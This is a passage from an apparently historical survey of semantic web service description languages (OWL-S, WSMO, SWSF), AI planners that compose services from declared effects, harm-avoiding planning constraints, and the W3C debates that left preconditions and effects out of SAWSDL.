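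With this definition, a program can check a description for mistakes before anyone relies on it. Suppose the ontology states that no account balance is ever below zero, and a provider describes a withdrawal whose only precondition is that the amount is not negative. No service could satisfy this description, because a client might ask for more than the account holds. The provider has to add the precondition that the amount is at most the balance. The opposite fault is a description that every service satisfies. Keller and colleagues showed that a program can detect both faults with an existing ontology reasoner, if the reasoner's language is expressive enough.

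Their definition kept the rule that a service has no obligations when its precondition is false. They mentioned a stricter alternative that rules out any run starting in such a state, and suggested that it might give WSMO a real distinction between preconditions and assumptions. The problem of unstated changes remained, because the definition tests only whether the last state makes the postcondition true. The shop that sells Ana's address therefore still satisfies its description. They left complete descriptions, and conditions that must hold throughout a call, for future work.

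### Matching Ana's goal

Ana wants to own *Emma*, and her software can write this as a WSMO goal:

```
goal OwnEmma
    capability
        effect        owns(Ana, Emma)
```

A goal has the same slots as a web service, and Ana needs only one of them. To test for a match, Kifer and colleagues required a logical proof. With *O* for the ontologies, In(*G*) for the input that the mediator constructs from the goal, *C*eff for the effects of the service and Post(*G*) for the goal translated into the provider's vocabulary, the condition is

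*O*, In(*G*), *C*eff ⊨ Post(*G*).

The symbol ⊨ means that the right side follows from the left. The program adds the shop's effects to its facts as if the sale had happened, checks whether Ana now owns *Emma*, removes the added facts, and moves on to the next shop. This discovery stage ignores preconditions. In the later contracting stage, Ana's software supplies a card number for the chosen shop, and the program also checks the precondition, still without making the purchase.

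An automatic match requires both sides to use exactly the same terms. The primer's goal, for a ticket from Innsbruck to Venice, specifies a reservation with an "item", while its ontology calls that attribute "reservationItem". A person can tell that the two names mean the same thing, but a program would fail to prove the match.

The proof also covers only what the goal mentions. A shop that charges Ana 12 euros matches just as well as one that gives the book away. She could add that the shop must not pass on her address, but the result would depend on which "not" her software used. With "neg", only a shop that explicitly states that it won't pass on her address would match, so providers would have a reason to make such statements. With "naf", a shop that doesn't mention the matter would match too, because a program could not derive that it passes the address on.

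Stollberg, Keller and colleagues later separated reusable goal templates from goal instances, which are concrete requests, in *Two-Phase Web Service Discovery Based on Rich Functional Descriptions*. They described both goals and services as transitions between states.

### SWSF: facts that change over time

SWSF put states into the language from the beginning. *Semantic Web Services Ontology (SWSO)* (Battle, Bernstein and colleagues, 2005) specifies SWSF's core ontology, which has two versions. FLOWS is written in first-order logic, and ROWS is written in a rule language. ROWS weakens some of the axioms because rules can express less.

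FLOWS extends the Process Specification Language, an ISO standard originally developed for exchanging descriptions of manufacturing processes. The language distinguishes an activity, such as selling a book, from its occurrences, which are the individual sales, each with a beginning and an end. A fluent is a fact whose value can change from one occurrence to the next. "Ana owns *Emma*" is a fluent that is false before the sale and true after it. The card's balance is also a fluent, so it can differ before and after the sale without contradiction.

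The process language also requires that fluents change only when activities occur. This rules out changes without a cause, but does not by itself limit the effects of selling a book to the fluents in that activity's description.

SWSF treats information as a change in what is known. Battle and colleagues observed that formal models of software usually cover inputs and outputs but not side effects, while models in manufacturing and robotics cover physical effects but not inputs and outputs. To combine the two, they treated an input as something that must be known before the process runs and an output as something known afterwards. A program knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation it considers possible. For example, Ana's software knows the price once it has excluded every situation in which the book costs something else. The 2005 version described only the knowledge of the system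 as a whole. Battle and colleagues planned to refine it to cover what each party knows, such as what the advertiser knows about Ana.

Their worked example is another bookseller, a process called simple_buy_book. Paraphrased, its description reads:

```
simple_buy_book
    input      client's identifier, name of the book
    output     confirmation of the request
    output     if the book is in stock:       its price
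    output     if the book is out of stock:   a rejection
    effect     if the book is in stock:       client's account debited by the price
```

The example has no precondition. Battle and colleagues argued that most software has no physical preconditions, so the process can always run and its conditions determine what happens. This removes the gap that OWL-S and WSMO leave when a precondition is false, but only for the cases the provider thinks of. The example covers a book that is out of stock but not an account with too little money.

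Outputs and effects each have their own condition, so an author has to write "in stock" once for the price and again for the debit. The author can therefore mistakenly describe a rejected order that still charges the client. OWL-S 1.1 prevents this by bundling outputs and effects into results that share a condition.

The only effect listed is the debit. The client's receipt of the book is missing, so Ana's software would not find this shop by searching for a way to own *Emma*. The price is also an output of the step that takes the money, so the client learns it only when charged. This is a teaching example, and a real provider would presumably add a separate step for the price. But its authors included some of the leading specialists in describing services, and they left out the effect the customer is paying for.

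Battle and colleagues expected providers to use the short notation rather than write first-order axioms by hand. A person or a program would then translate the notation into axioms. The purpose of the logic was to define what the descriptions mean. For discovery, composition and verification, developers would write specialised programs rather than run general theorem provers on the axioms.

### What the groups disagreed about

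| | OWL-S | WSMO | SWSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | OWL for inputs and outputs; the provider chooses KIF, SWRL or another language for preconditions and effects | WSML, a family of five related languages | First-order logic, with a partial translation into rules |
| Conditional effects | Each result has one condition for its output and effect | No separate slot; the author writes the condition into the effect formula | Each output and each effect can have its own condition |
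| Information and world | Inputs and outputs are information; preconditions and effects concern the world | Preconditions and postconditions concern information; assumptions and effects concern the world | Inputs and outputs are knowledge before and after; effects concern the world |
| Who wrote the vocabulary | Mainly US university researchers and SRI, under a DARPA programme | DERI with BT, the Open University and SAP, largely with European public funding | Researchers at SRI, NIST, Stanford, Toronto, Bell Labs, Hewlett-Packard and elsewhere |

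The groups met in June 2005 at a W3C workshop in Innsbruck, with 82 participants. According to the W3C summary (2005), their approaches to describing a single action were similar, and most of the argument was about what to build around it.

John Domingue presented WSMO's case for goals and mediators. The WSMO group wanted clients to state their goals independently of any provider, which works only if something translates between clients and providers. An OWL-S provider can describe a mediator like any other service, and Domingue agreed that any web service can act as one. The disagreement was over whether mediation should be a standard part of the infrastructure, so that clients need not deal with it.

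Bijan Parsia, speaking for OWL-S, emphasised composition. A program that combines services automatically needs a fairly rich description of the steps in each one, which the OWL-S process model supplies. The sharpest criticism came from Benjamin Grosof, one of the SWSF authors, who said that the process model lacked a formal semantics. Without one, two programs can interpret the same description differently without either being wrong. McIlraith argued that first-order logic could express the constraints needed to describe processes and that OWL could not. The SWSF group also wanted to represent the process languages that companies were already using, such as BPEL, which OWL-S had not set out to do.

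WSMO's designers made the same complaint about the formal side of OWL-S, but it applied to WSMO too. Keller and colleagues wrote in 2006 that neither OWL-S nor WSMO had a clear and unambiguous semantics for its functional descriptions. Other researchers used less logic. WSDL-S, another proposal at the workshop, did not prescribe a language for preconditions and effects. A later European project reduced WSMO to a small vocabulary, which SOA4All's *Defining WSMO-Lite as an Extension of SAWSDL* sets out.

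The choice of logic mattered little to the systems people were building in 2005. According to W3C's summary, many projects matched the types of inputs and outputs, which was enough for simple composition. Most did very little with formulas for preconditions and effects, and researchers had not yet settled which expressions to allow or how a program should evaluate them.

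## Composing services automatically from declared effects

By 2005, however, a few research groups had written programs that used effects to combine services. They treated composition as a planning problem of the kind STRIPS had solved for Shakey. Each service becomes an operator, with the preconditions and effects from its description. The client's situation is the initial state, and its wish is the goal. A planner then searches for services *a*₁ to *a*ₙ that lead from the initial state *s*₀ to a state containing the goal *G*. For every step *i*,

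Pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ and *s*ᵢ = Result(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ), and at the end *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ.

The planner needs only the descriptions, so it can try thousands of sequences without calling a single service.

### A plan worked by hand

Ana wants her friend Ben to have a copy of *Emma*, but her card has expired. Her software has descriptions of four services, two from her bank, one from a bookshop and one from a courier:

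```
RenewCard(card)
    Precondition:   Expired(card)
    Delete list:    Expired(card)
    Add list:       Valid(card)

CancelCard(card)
    Precondition:   Valid(card)
    Delete list:    Valid(card)
    Add list:       Cancelled(card)

BuyBook(buyer, book, card)
    Precondition:   Holds(buyer, card), Valid(card), Owns(Shop, book)
    Delete list:    Owns(Shop, book)
    Add list:       Owns(buyer, book), Charged(card, 12)

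SendParcel(sender, receiver, item, card)
    Precondition:   Holds(sender, card), Valid(card), Owns(sender, item)
    Delete list:    Owns(sender, item)
    Add list:       Owns(receiver, item), Charged(card, 6)
```

The goal is Owns(Ben, Emma). In the initial state only RenewCard can run, because the other three services need a valid card. After the renewal the planner can choose between CancelCard and BuyBook. No service accepts a cancelled card, so a planner that tries CancelCard has to backtrack and choose BuyBook instead. Ana can then send the parcel.

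| Step | Facts after the step |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Holds(Ana, card7), Expired(card7), Owns(Shop, Emma) |
| RenewCard | Holds(Ana, card7), Valid(card7), Owns(Shop, Emma) |
| BuyBook | Holds(Ana, card7), Valid(card7), Owns(Ana, Emma), Charged(card7, 12) |
| SendParcel | Holds(Ana, card7), Valid(card7), Owns(Ben, Emma), Charged(card7, 12), Charged(card7, 6) |

The last state contains two charges that the goal does not mention. They did not affect the search, but Ana's software could add them up and ask her whether she wants to spend 18 euros.

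SendParcel needs the precondition Holds. If the courier had left it out, the planner would find a shorter plan, in which it renews Ana's card and uses it to pay the courier to carry the book straight from the shop to Ben. Every step of that plan would satisfy the descriptions, even though nobody would have paid for the book.

### Real lookups and simulated purchases

In this example Ana's software knows from the start that the shop has a copy of *Emma*, but on the web a program usually has to find out such facts. McIlraith, Son and Zeng (2001), in *Semantic Web Services*, distinguished information-providing services, such as flight schedules, from world-altering ones, such as flight bookings. A planner can look up a schedule while it is still planning, but it should not book a flight until the plan is complete.

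McIlraith and Son (2002), in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, built a travel planner around this distinction. They expected most compositions to be short, with many similar services available for each step. They also thought it wasteful to plan each trip from scratch, since people all follow roughly the same procedure and the difficulty lies in choosing options that suit the traveller. So they wrote the procedure once, in Golog, a logic programming language from the University of Toronto for specifying complex actions, and left the choices open.

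Their Golog interpreter takes an action only if it is possible (its preconditions hold) and desirable for the user. One example user, Marielle, wants to fly only if the drive takes more than three hours, and must be at home on certain dates. The interpreter applies these constraints during the search, so it never spends time on trips she would reject. In the travel procedure, if booking a flight is undesirable, the interpreter tries a rental car from home instead.

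McIlraith and Son also added a looser kind of sequence to Golog. In an ordinary sequence, the program fails if the next step's precondition is false, but in theirs the interpreter may insert other services to make it true. For instance, if a flight booking has pushed the traveller's credit card over its limit, the interpreter can search for actions that reduce the balance before it rents a car. This is the part of the system that plans from effects, as Ana's software did with her expired card. They advised using the looser sequence with some discretion because the search could require a lot of computation.

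The interpreter calls the information services but only simulates the world-altering ones. It then produces a list of bookings and purchases to carry out. McIlraith and Son compared this to a person who looks up flights online and buys nothing until the whole trip fits together. In a footnote, they mentioned that the program could first show the list to a human for approval. They treated this step as optional, but it takes little extra work once a program knows which calls change the world.

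The method relies on the looked-up facts staying true until the program acts on them. McIlraith and Son considered this assumption reasonable for flight schedules and a shop's merchandise, though not for share prices. Where the assumption was doubtful, a monitoring program could repeat the lookups during execution.

They proved their interpreter correct under these assumptions and tested the travel procedure with various tasks and user constraints, but reported no timings. Commercial sites had no semantic descriptions, so the system extracted live data from web pages, such as driving times from Yahoo. They still wrote most of the logical descriptions of the actions by hand, and they did not let the program buy anything, for "obvious practical (and financial!) reasons".

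### Hierarchical planning with SHOP2

Sirin, Parsia and colleagues at the University of Maryland connected the SHOP2 planner directly to OWL-S in *HTN Planning for Web Service Composition Using SHOP2* (2004). SHOP2 had won one of the top four awards among 14 entrants in the 2002 International Planning Competition. It is a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner, which splits a task into smaller tasks until each one is a single operator. It splits tasks by following methods, which are recipes that a person has written in advance.

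An OWL-S composite process is already made of smaller steps, so it suits SHOP2, a planner that breaks tasks into subtasks. Sirin and colleagues wrote a translator that turns composite processes into methods and atomic processes into operators, with positive effects in the operator's add list and negative effects in its delete list. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that SHOP2 finds exactly the plans allowed by Narayanan and McIlraith's formal semantics for OWL-S.

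The test case for SHOP2 came from a well-known *Scientific American* article on the Semantic Web. Bill and Joan's mother needs a prescription filled, two diagnostic tests and a follow-up visit to her doctor. Ideally the two tests are close together in time and place, so one of her children can drive her to both in a single trip. Otherwise the tests should be on different days, with Bill and Joan driving once each. The follow-up must come after both tests, and every appointment must fit the driver's calendar. SHOP2 looks up the clinics' free times while it plans, simulates the bookings, and backtracks when a choice can't lead to a valid plan. The user can inspect the finished plan, reject it and try again with other constraints.

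SHOP2 found the best solution in every version of the problem tested, including one in which no nearby clinics had matching times. The paper gives no figures for planning time but reports that calls to remote services took up most of it.

The researchers wrote the OWL-S descriptions for the demonstration themselves, because the real services available had only WSDL descriptions. For the CVS online pharmacy, they had to write the WSDL file too. They built stand-ins for services that did not exist and for those they could not sensibly use in a demonstration, such as one that would book a doctor's appointment on every run. They wrote the preconditions directly in SHOP2's notation because OWL-S 1.0 had no concrete syntax for them.

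The translator also requires every atomic process to have either outputs or effects, but not both. SHOP2 needs this division because, while planning, it calls the services with outputs and must never call those with effects. The requirement excludes the standard OWL-S bookseller, which returns a receipt and transfers a book in the same call.

### Planning without a recipe: OWLS-XPlan

An HTN planner can find only the plans its methods allow. *Semantic Web Service Composition Planning with OWLS-Xplan* (Klusch, Gerber and Schmidt, 2005) describes a system meant to also combine services in ways nobody had written down. It converts OWL-S 1.1 descriptions into PDDL and passes them to a planner called XPlan, which uses methods where they help and can keep the useful steps of a method while dropping the rest. If no method works, XPlan searches over individual services.

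PDDL has no field for information that a service returns. The converter therefore turns each output into an effect stating that the agent now "has knowledge about" the item, and each input into a matching precondition. The planner can then place a service that needs a hospital's address after one that supplies it. However, the effect records only that the agent has the address, not the address itself. XPlan can call external functions during planning to use actual values.

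XPlan chooses which service to try next by estimating how far each resulting state is from the goal. It gets the estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which services never delete anything. In Ana's case, after the renewal, buying the book would leave an estimated one step to the goal. Cancelling would leave no route to the goal even in the easier version, so XPlan would choose to buy the book without exploring what follows a cancellation.

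Klusch and Gerber, in *Evaluation of Service Composition Planning With OWLS-XPlan*, tested XPlan on 122 problems from the planning competition and gave it no methods. It solved nearly 97 per cent, about as many as the planner it was based on. SHOP2 did worse on small and medium problems and very well on large ones, where its methods suited the task. These problems test how well a planner searches and involve no web service descriptions.

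Klusch and Gerber measured speed on actual OWL-S services, using a laptop with a 1.8 GHz processor. Converting collections of 19 to 680 services into PDDL took less than 15 seconds, and converting and planning together took less than 2.5 seconds for collections of 17 to 51 services. Speed was not an obstacle at that scale, but the user had to supply the initial state as an ontology, which they called a major hurdle for inexperienced users. The group used the system in a prototype that planned medical transport for patients.

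### Where plans break

The planner's own simulated actions can make the facts it has looked up out of date. Suppose SHOP2 looks up a hospital's free appointments and then simulates booking the one at ten o'clock. If it looks them up again, ten o'clock is still listed as free because the booking was only simulated, and the planner may use it twice. Sirin and colleagues solved this by calling each information service only once for any given set of inputs and storing the answer. They also had to assume that no one else changes the information during planning, although other patients are booking appointments at the same hospital.

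A service may also fail when the program calls it. OWLS-XPlan checks each step's preconditions before running it, and if one is false it searches for a new plan from the current state. If another customer buys the last copy of *Emma* while the bank is renewing Ana's card, her software can look for another shop with little lost. If the courier refuses the parcel after she has paid for the book, the new plan starts with 12 euros already spent. The software can recover the money only if some provider has described a refund service.

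Some answers arrive only as part of a change to the world. A booking service might assign a seat, and later steps might depend on which seat it is. The planner cannot call such a service in advance, so it would need a plan with branches for the possible answers. Sirin and colleagues left this for future work, and XPlan also produced only fixed sequences. (Predicting a service's answers would at least require the provider to list them, which is what the conditional results in OWL-S were for.)

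Indirect consequences cause trouble even in very simple ontologies. If an ontology defines "belongs to" as the reverse of "owns", BuyBook removes the fact that the shop owns *Emma*, but a separate fact that *Emma* belongs to the shop may remain in the planner's state. Sirin and colleagues had this problem when they replaced SHOP2's own reasoning with Pellet, an OWL reasoner. They avoided it by accepting only descriptions whose effects do not mention such derived relations.

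SHOP2 and XPlan also dropped OWL's open-world assumption and treated every unstated fact as false. Klusch and Gerber wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no implemented planner handled that assumption.

Using the logic properly raises the question of how much computation it takes. *Integrating Description Logics and Action Formalisms* (Baader, Lutz and colleagues, 2005) describes states, preconditions and effects in description logics, the family of logics on which OWL is based. These can express more than a planner's list of simple facts, for example that every card Ana holds comes from some European bank. The paper studies two tasks: checking whether each service in a given sequence will be able to run when its turn comes (executability), and checking whether a given fact will be true after the sequence (projection).

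Both tasks were about as hard as ordinary reasoning in the same logic. That is encouraging because reasoners for such logics existed, but in a logic as rich as OWL's, reasoning time can grow exponentially with the size of the description in the worst case. The tasks also check only a sequence that someone has already chosen, whereas a planner must check many. Natural extensions of the framework ran into semantic as well as computational problems. In Sirin and colleagues' small example, Pellet lengthened planning, but remote calls still took most of the time.

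### Testing on services without effects

The demonstrations used services that the researchers had described themselves, so they could not show how well planning or matching would work on services described by others. *Evaluation of Semantic Service Discovery*, by Küster, Lausen and König-Ries, surveyed the evaluations available in 2007 and found very few. At least 20 projects, with more than 70 million euros between them, had worked directly on semantic services under the European Union's research programme for 2002 to 2006 alone. Yet Küster and colleagues found no thorough and objective comparison of the programs that match requests with services.

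The only sizeable public test collection was OWLS-TC, from the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence. The October 2006 version contained 582 services in OWL-S. As far as Küster and colleagues could tell, all of them described only inputs and outputs, with no preconditions or effects. One service takes a car and returns a price, but its formal description doesn't specify whether it sells the car, rents it out, quotes the price of a used one, or gives the cost of its yearly inspection.

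Many of the collection's services also looked artificial, although its manual stated that most came from public UDDI registries. A service for the price of a camera and one for the price of fish differed only in their text for human readers. One query was for the combined price of a car and a bicycle, and at least eleven services offered exactly that, which suggests that someone had written them to fit the query.

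OWLS-TC was the basis for the S3 contest on semantic service selection, which began in 2007. The contest measured response time, precision (the share of returned services that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant services that are returned). Küster and colleagues doubted that this would produce meaningful results. They argued that a matcher that works by logic will find every match that follows from the descriptions, so the most important thing to test is how well a description language captures real services. A contest with ready-made descriptions does not test that. The organisers agreed that the collection was only a starting point, and set up a wiki where others could help build a better one.

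The Semantic Web Service Challenge, a series of workshops, took the opposite approach. Its organisers described problems in plain language and let each team write formal descriptions in whatever language it preferred. In one problem, the team's program had to choose among five shipping services modelled on the order forms of real companies. The first requests involved only the destination, and later, harder ones involved weight, price and delivery times. Every service actually ran, so the organisers could verify a solution by inspecting the SOAP messages.

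This was a fairer test but a small one, with about a dozen services. The organisers had hoped to show that teams with richer descriptions could adapt more easily when a problem changed, but they found this extremely difficult to measure. Counting lines of description did not reflect how usable an approach was, and teams that joined late could see all the difficulty levels in advance. The organisers also accepted that automatic discovery was not widely used in practice. According to Küster and colleagues, researchers still agreed little on what information a service description should contain.

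*Semantic Web Service Search*, by Klusch, Kapahnke and colleagues, summarised the S3 contest's 2012 results. The best three programs for OWL-S reached average precision scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.85, where 1 means the program ranks all relevant services ahead of all others. All three combined logical matching of inputs and outputs with looser similarity measures, such as comparing text. The survey's explanation for their success does not involve effects. Programs that reasoned heavily about services took an average of 2.3 to 18.3 seconds per query, while a lighter program answered in an eighth of a second and still scored 0.80.

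In the same survey, Klusch and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether the advantages of semantic descriptions justify the manual and computational effort. By then people had been writing such descriptions for more than a decade.

### Planning to avoid harm

The systems above used effects to reach a goal, but seven years before DAML-S, Weld and Etzioni (1994) at the University of Washington had used them to prevent damage. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, is named after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Its main example is a software agent that a user tells to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. An ordinary planner would accept this plan because the goal concerns only disk space.

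Weld and Etzioni gave users two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no step may make false. To protect files without a backup, the user writes

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)).

For every file *f*, either a backup exists on tape or the file itself still does. Formally, let *W*₀ be the state when the user gives the command and *W*ⱼ the state after step *j*. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every step *j* and every way θ of filling in the variables,

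if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

A condition that was already false at the start therefore does not restrict the plan. If a file is already readable by everyone, the agent does not have to make it private, but it must not expose other files. Oddly, if Ana had asked her software not to invalidate her card, the software could still have renewed the card and then cancelled it, because the card had expired when she gave the command.

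Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and computes the circumstances in which the effect would violate it. Deleting paper.tex has the effect that paper.tex is no longer a file, which violates the constraint if there is no backup on tape. The planner then has four options:

- It can disavow the problem, if the effect was already true at the start.
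- It can confront the effect, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. For example, a copy command may overwrite a file only if the names are the same, so the planner picks another name.
- It can evade the harm by making the rest of the constraint true. In this case it would back up paper.tex before deleting it.
- It can refuse to use the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

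The file exists and the delete command always deletes it, so the planner can only evade or refuse. If it finds no safe plan, it should refuse the user's request.

A "restore" constraint is weaker, allowing the agent to change something as long as it restores it by the end, for instance by recompressing any files it had to uncompress. The user's goal overrides a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then tries to add clean-up steps. If one of the clean-up goals proves impossible, the planner drops it and moves on to the next.

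The check itself is fast, since the time per constraint grows with the number of the action's effects times the size of the constraint. Its influence on the whole search is less predictable. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe plan, or may never finish. Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each state is, or making it prove that each action is harmless, but rejected both because they would take too much computation.

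Weld and Etzioni's planner requires far more of its action descriptions than the planners for web services do. It must have complete and correct information about the initial state, and only the agent may change the world. Every action must have entirely predictable effects, and its description must list all of them, including the indirect ones, because Weld and Etzioni did not allow general rules from which a program could derive those. They called the need to list every effect unpalatable, though standard in planning, and said the most important assumptions to relax were complete information and a world that only the agent changes.

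A research group can come close to this for a delete command, whose behaviour it can study, but it is much harder with services that belong to other companies. If the bookseller's description leaves out the sale of addresses, a constraint that Ana's address must stay private will not stop the purchase.

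## Standardisation, 2005 to 2007: preconditions and effects are left out

Planners needed descriptions that few providers had written, but providers of SOAP services already published WSDL files. In November 2005, IBM and the University of Georgia submitted a proposal to W3C, called WSDL-S, for adding preconditions and effects to those files. In *Web Service Semantics*, Akkiraju, Farrell and colleagues (2005) gave two reasons for not using OWL-S instead. A provider with a WSDL file would have to describe its service's inputs and outputs a second time in the OWL-S profile. It would also have to use OWL, even if its data models were already in another notation, such as UML. Akkiraju and colleagues granted that OWL-S was the richer language, but thought that developers were more likely to adopt an extension of something they knew.

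### Two new elements in the WSDL file

WSDL-S adds a precondition element and an effect element to each operation. Different effects can hold depending on whether the operation succeeded.

Either element can contain a formula, stored as text, or a modelReference. This is an attribute whose value identifies a concept in some model outside the WSDL file. The provider chooses the language in both cases. The main example is a service that takes purchase orders, here in simplified notation:

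```
operation processPurchaseOrder
    input          billing details with account number, item, quantity, due date
    output         order confirmation
    precondition   POOntology#AccountExists
    effect         POOntology#ItemReserved
```

This is far less work than the OWL-S version of the bookseller, but it gives a program less information. Nothing in the file connects AccountExists to the account number in the order, so the program has to find out from the ontology whose account must exist, if the ontology covers that. The client sends billing details, but the only effect listed is that the item is reserved, so readers have to use common sense to decide whether the customer then owes money.

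### The charter for SAWSDL

W3C published the submission with a comment by its staff member Bournez, *Team Comment on Web Service Semantics*. Bournez called semantic annotation of service descriptions an obvious first step and announced that W3C was preparing a charter for a working group. Bournez also noted that WSDL 2.0, the new version W3C was finishing, already had inputs and outputs but not preconditions and effects.

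The working group began in March 2006 with a year to produce a standard called Semantic Annotations for WSDL, or SAWSDL. Its W3C charter required it to use WSDL-S as one of its inputs. The charter also lists four things the group is not to do, and the third is to "discuss expression of Web services constraints and capabilities, including precondition and effect". Another item barred the group from adding semantics for components that WSDL 2.0 does not define, which would have had much the same result on its own.

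The early draft evidently borrowed from WSDL-S. In April the chair, Jacek Kopecky (2006) of DERI, listed four places where preconditions and effects still appeared in the draft and asked the two editors to remove them. One editor, Joel Farrell of IBM, had helped write WSDL-S.

### Hendler's objection

On 8 June 2006 Jim Hendler, a member of the group, wrote to its mailing list that he had come to think it was a mistake not to have fought for preconditions and effects. Hendler worked at the University of Maryland, where Sirin, Parsia and colleagues had connected SHOP2 to OWL-S. He wrote that his laboratory and its three industrial partners could not "get to first base" without at least telling services that change the world, such as buying a book, from those that do not, such as asking what it costs. Whenever he wanted to join a discussion on the list, his question came down to this distinction,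 which was out of scope. He planned to withdraw his own group, but first wanted to be sure he had understood the situation.

At minimum, Hendler asked for one yes-or-no fact about each operation, without formulas or variables. OWL-S had tried to provide much more.

Kopecky (2006) replied two days later. He agreed that the distinction was useful and said that WSDL 2.0 already had an extension for it, Operation Safety, which would be trivial to carry over to WSDL 1.1. For anything more detailed, he suggested modelReference, whose target would have to identify a formula as a precondition or an effect. The target could also specify the context for evaluating the formula.

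Kopecky was also willing to consider preconditions and effects for the standard itself, if someone submitted a complete proposal that did not cause significant controversy. Until then, members could discuss the subject on the mailing list but not in meetings. The group could then show the finished proposal to W3C's member organisations when it asked them to change the charter.

Parsia (2006) wrote that the safety flag seemed to cover "a fair bit". He disliked attaching preconditions and effects as separate references because they often share variables. In the bookseller example, the card that must be valid is also the card that the shop charges. When asked for an uncontroversial proposal, he replied "Ha". He thought one could do something reasonable with SPARQL, the W3C's query language for RDF, but only as one way of modelling preconditions and effects, not the definitive one.

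Hendler's group almost certainly left the working group. The minutes of 27 June, in W3C's *Semantic Annotations for WSDL WG teleconference* (2006), list eight people present and seven who sent regrets, and none of the initials match Hendler's. *Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema: Usage Guide* (Akkiraju and Sapkota, 2007) lists the working group's members as of August 2007, and neither Hendler nor anyone else from Maryland is among them. At the June meeting, Farrell suggested citing WSDL-S in the draft to explain why the draft left out preconditions and effects.

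### What the safety flag asserts

The W3C standard for WSDL 2.0, finished in June 2007, lets a provider mark an operation with the attribute safe="true" to assert that it is safe for users to call. In web architecture, an operation is safe if its caller incurs no obligation and asks for no change of state. Web browsers rely on a similar distinction in HTTP.

The opposite value does not assert the opposite. According to the standard, "false" means that the provider has made no assertion and the operation may or may not be safe. A missing attribute counts as "false". The provider should mark every operation that meets the definition, but does not have to. For four operations at imaginary bookshops, the flag works out like this:

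| Operation | What it does | Flag | What a client learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a price | Changes nothing | "true" | The provider asserts that the call is safe |
| Quote a price | Changes nothing | missing | Nothing |
| Sell a book | Charges the card | "false" or missing | Nothing |
| Sell a book | Charges the card | "true" | The provider asserts, wrongly, that the call is safe |

Parsia's "fair bit" is a reasonable description. Hendler's software has to ask a person before every call unless providers mark some as safe. If they mark their price quotes, it can request those freely and ask only about the rest. The flag cannot help software find a shop that sells books, because no value of it means that something will change. It also covers only what the caller asks for and is held responsible for. A shop that sells a record of each price query to an advertiser could arguably still mark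 the query as safe, since Ana did not request the sale and owes nothing for it.

Still, the flag improves on the OWL-S list of effects in one respect. A missing effect in OWL-S is easy to misread as a promise that nothing happens, whereas WSDL 2.0 says outright that a missing flag promises nothing. (The readOnlyHint label on AI tools takes a similar approach.)

In May 2004, Stuart Williams wrote on behalf of W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), the committee that had asked for the flag. He said the TAG was generally pleased but had a small concern about the case in the table's fourth row, where a provider marks an unsafe operation as safe, by accident or out of malice. The TAG encouraged the WSDL group to discuss such misuse in its documents, but the part of the finished standard that defines the flag does not mention it.

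### Who should set the flag

The safety flag was originally in the core of WSDL 2.0. In 2005 a reviewer asked why safety was the only semantic declaration there. Marsh (2005), the WSDL group's chair, reported another complaint to the TAG, that tools could not work out a useful value for the flag. Programmers typically generated WSDL files from their code. A generator can read the types of a method's parameters, but it cannot easily determine whether the method commits anyone to anything. The critics feared that this would keep most people from using the flag.

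Some members of the WSDL group objected to removing the flag and others objected to keeping it. As a compromise, the group moved it out of the core into a supplementary document and used it to set the default HTTP method. If the provider has not chosen a method, the client uses GET, which is meant for retrieving information, for operations marked safe and POST for unmarked ones.

Connolly (2005), a W3C staff member, answered the next day that he would not expect a tool to infer the value, because the whole point was for the designer to think about whether the operation is safe. He also doubted that moving the flag was a good idea. Connolly was right that safety depends on what the provider intends a call to commit people to, which often isn't clear from the code. But his answer does not resolve the worry about adoption, because the flag would depend on each designer considering a question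 that the software would never require them to answer.

Two years later, Kopecky (2007) tried to bring the flag into SAWSDL. He argued that safety was clearly a semantic annotation, because it concerns what an operation does, or does not do, rather than the structure of its messages. He proposed replacing the attribute with a modelReference to a concept called SafeInteraction. Marsh would ideally have accepted this proposal. He found the link between safety and HTTP methods artificial, since a provider that wants GET can simply specify it.

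Other members of the WSDL group had reservations, which Kopecky passed on to the TAG in *WSDL 2.0 operation safety annotation in SAWSDL?* (2007). The change might delay WSDL 2.0, which was nearly finished, and the longer notation would be a nuisance for people who wrote WSDL by hand. An operation might also carry references to several concepts, so that someone skimming the file would not notice the one that meant "safe". The group decided to leave the flag where it was. The SAWSDL group's minutes for 6 March, in W3C's *Semantic Annotations for WSDL WG teleconference* (2007), record that Kopecky asked whether anyone wanted to talk about an alternative and that the answer was "rather not".

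### A reference of no particular kind

W3C published *Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema* (SAWSDL; Farrell and Lausen, 2007) as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, on 28 August 2007. SAWSDL defines three attributes. Two link to scripts that convert between XML messages and ontology data. The third, modelReference, holds a set of identifiers, each of which points to a concept in a semantic model. A provider can put it on an interface, an operation, an error message, or the data types of inputs and outputs.

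Farrell and Lausen left almost everything else open. A concept can be a class, a logical formula or anything else with an identifier. If an element has several references, they all apply, but the standard defines no logical relationship between them. It does not specify how a program should obtain the document that defines a concept.

In their main example, an operation for ordering goods points to a concept named RequestPurchaseOrder. Farrell and Lausen described this as a verb that gives a rough indication of what the operation does, so that a program searching for services has fewer inputs and outputs to compare. A program that knows the concept can conclude that the call places an order. The interface that contains the operation uses the same attribute to point to the product category "electronics". The attribute does not show that one reference describes an action and the other a type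 of goods. An effect would be referenced through the same attribute, so a program would recognise it as an effect only if it already understood the vocabulary it came from.

People noticed the omission before the standard was finished. Hurrassinger (2006) compared the September draft with WSDL-S and asked a W3C mailing list why the precondition and effect elements were missing. Reviewers of the group's Usage Guide asked how to reference preconditions and effects, and in November Akkiraju (2006) asked two lists for examples in any language.

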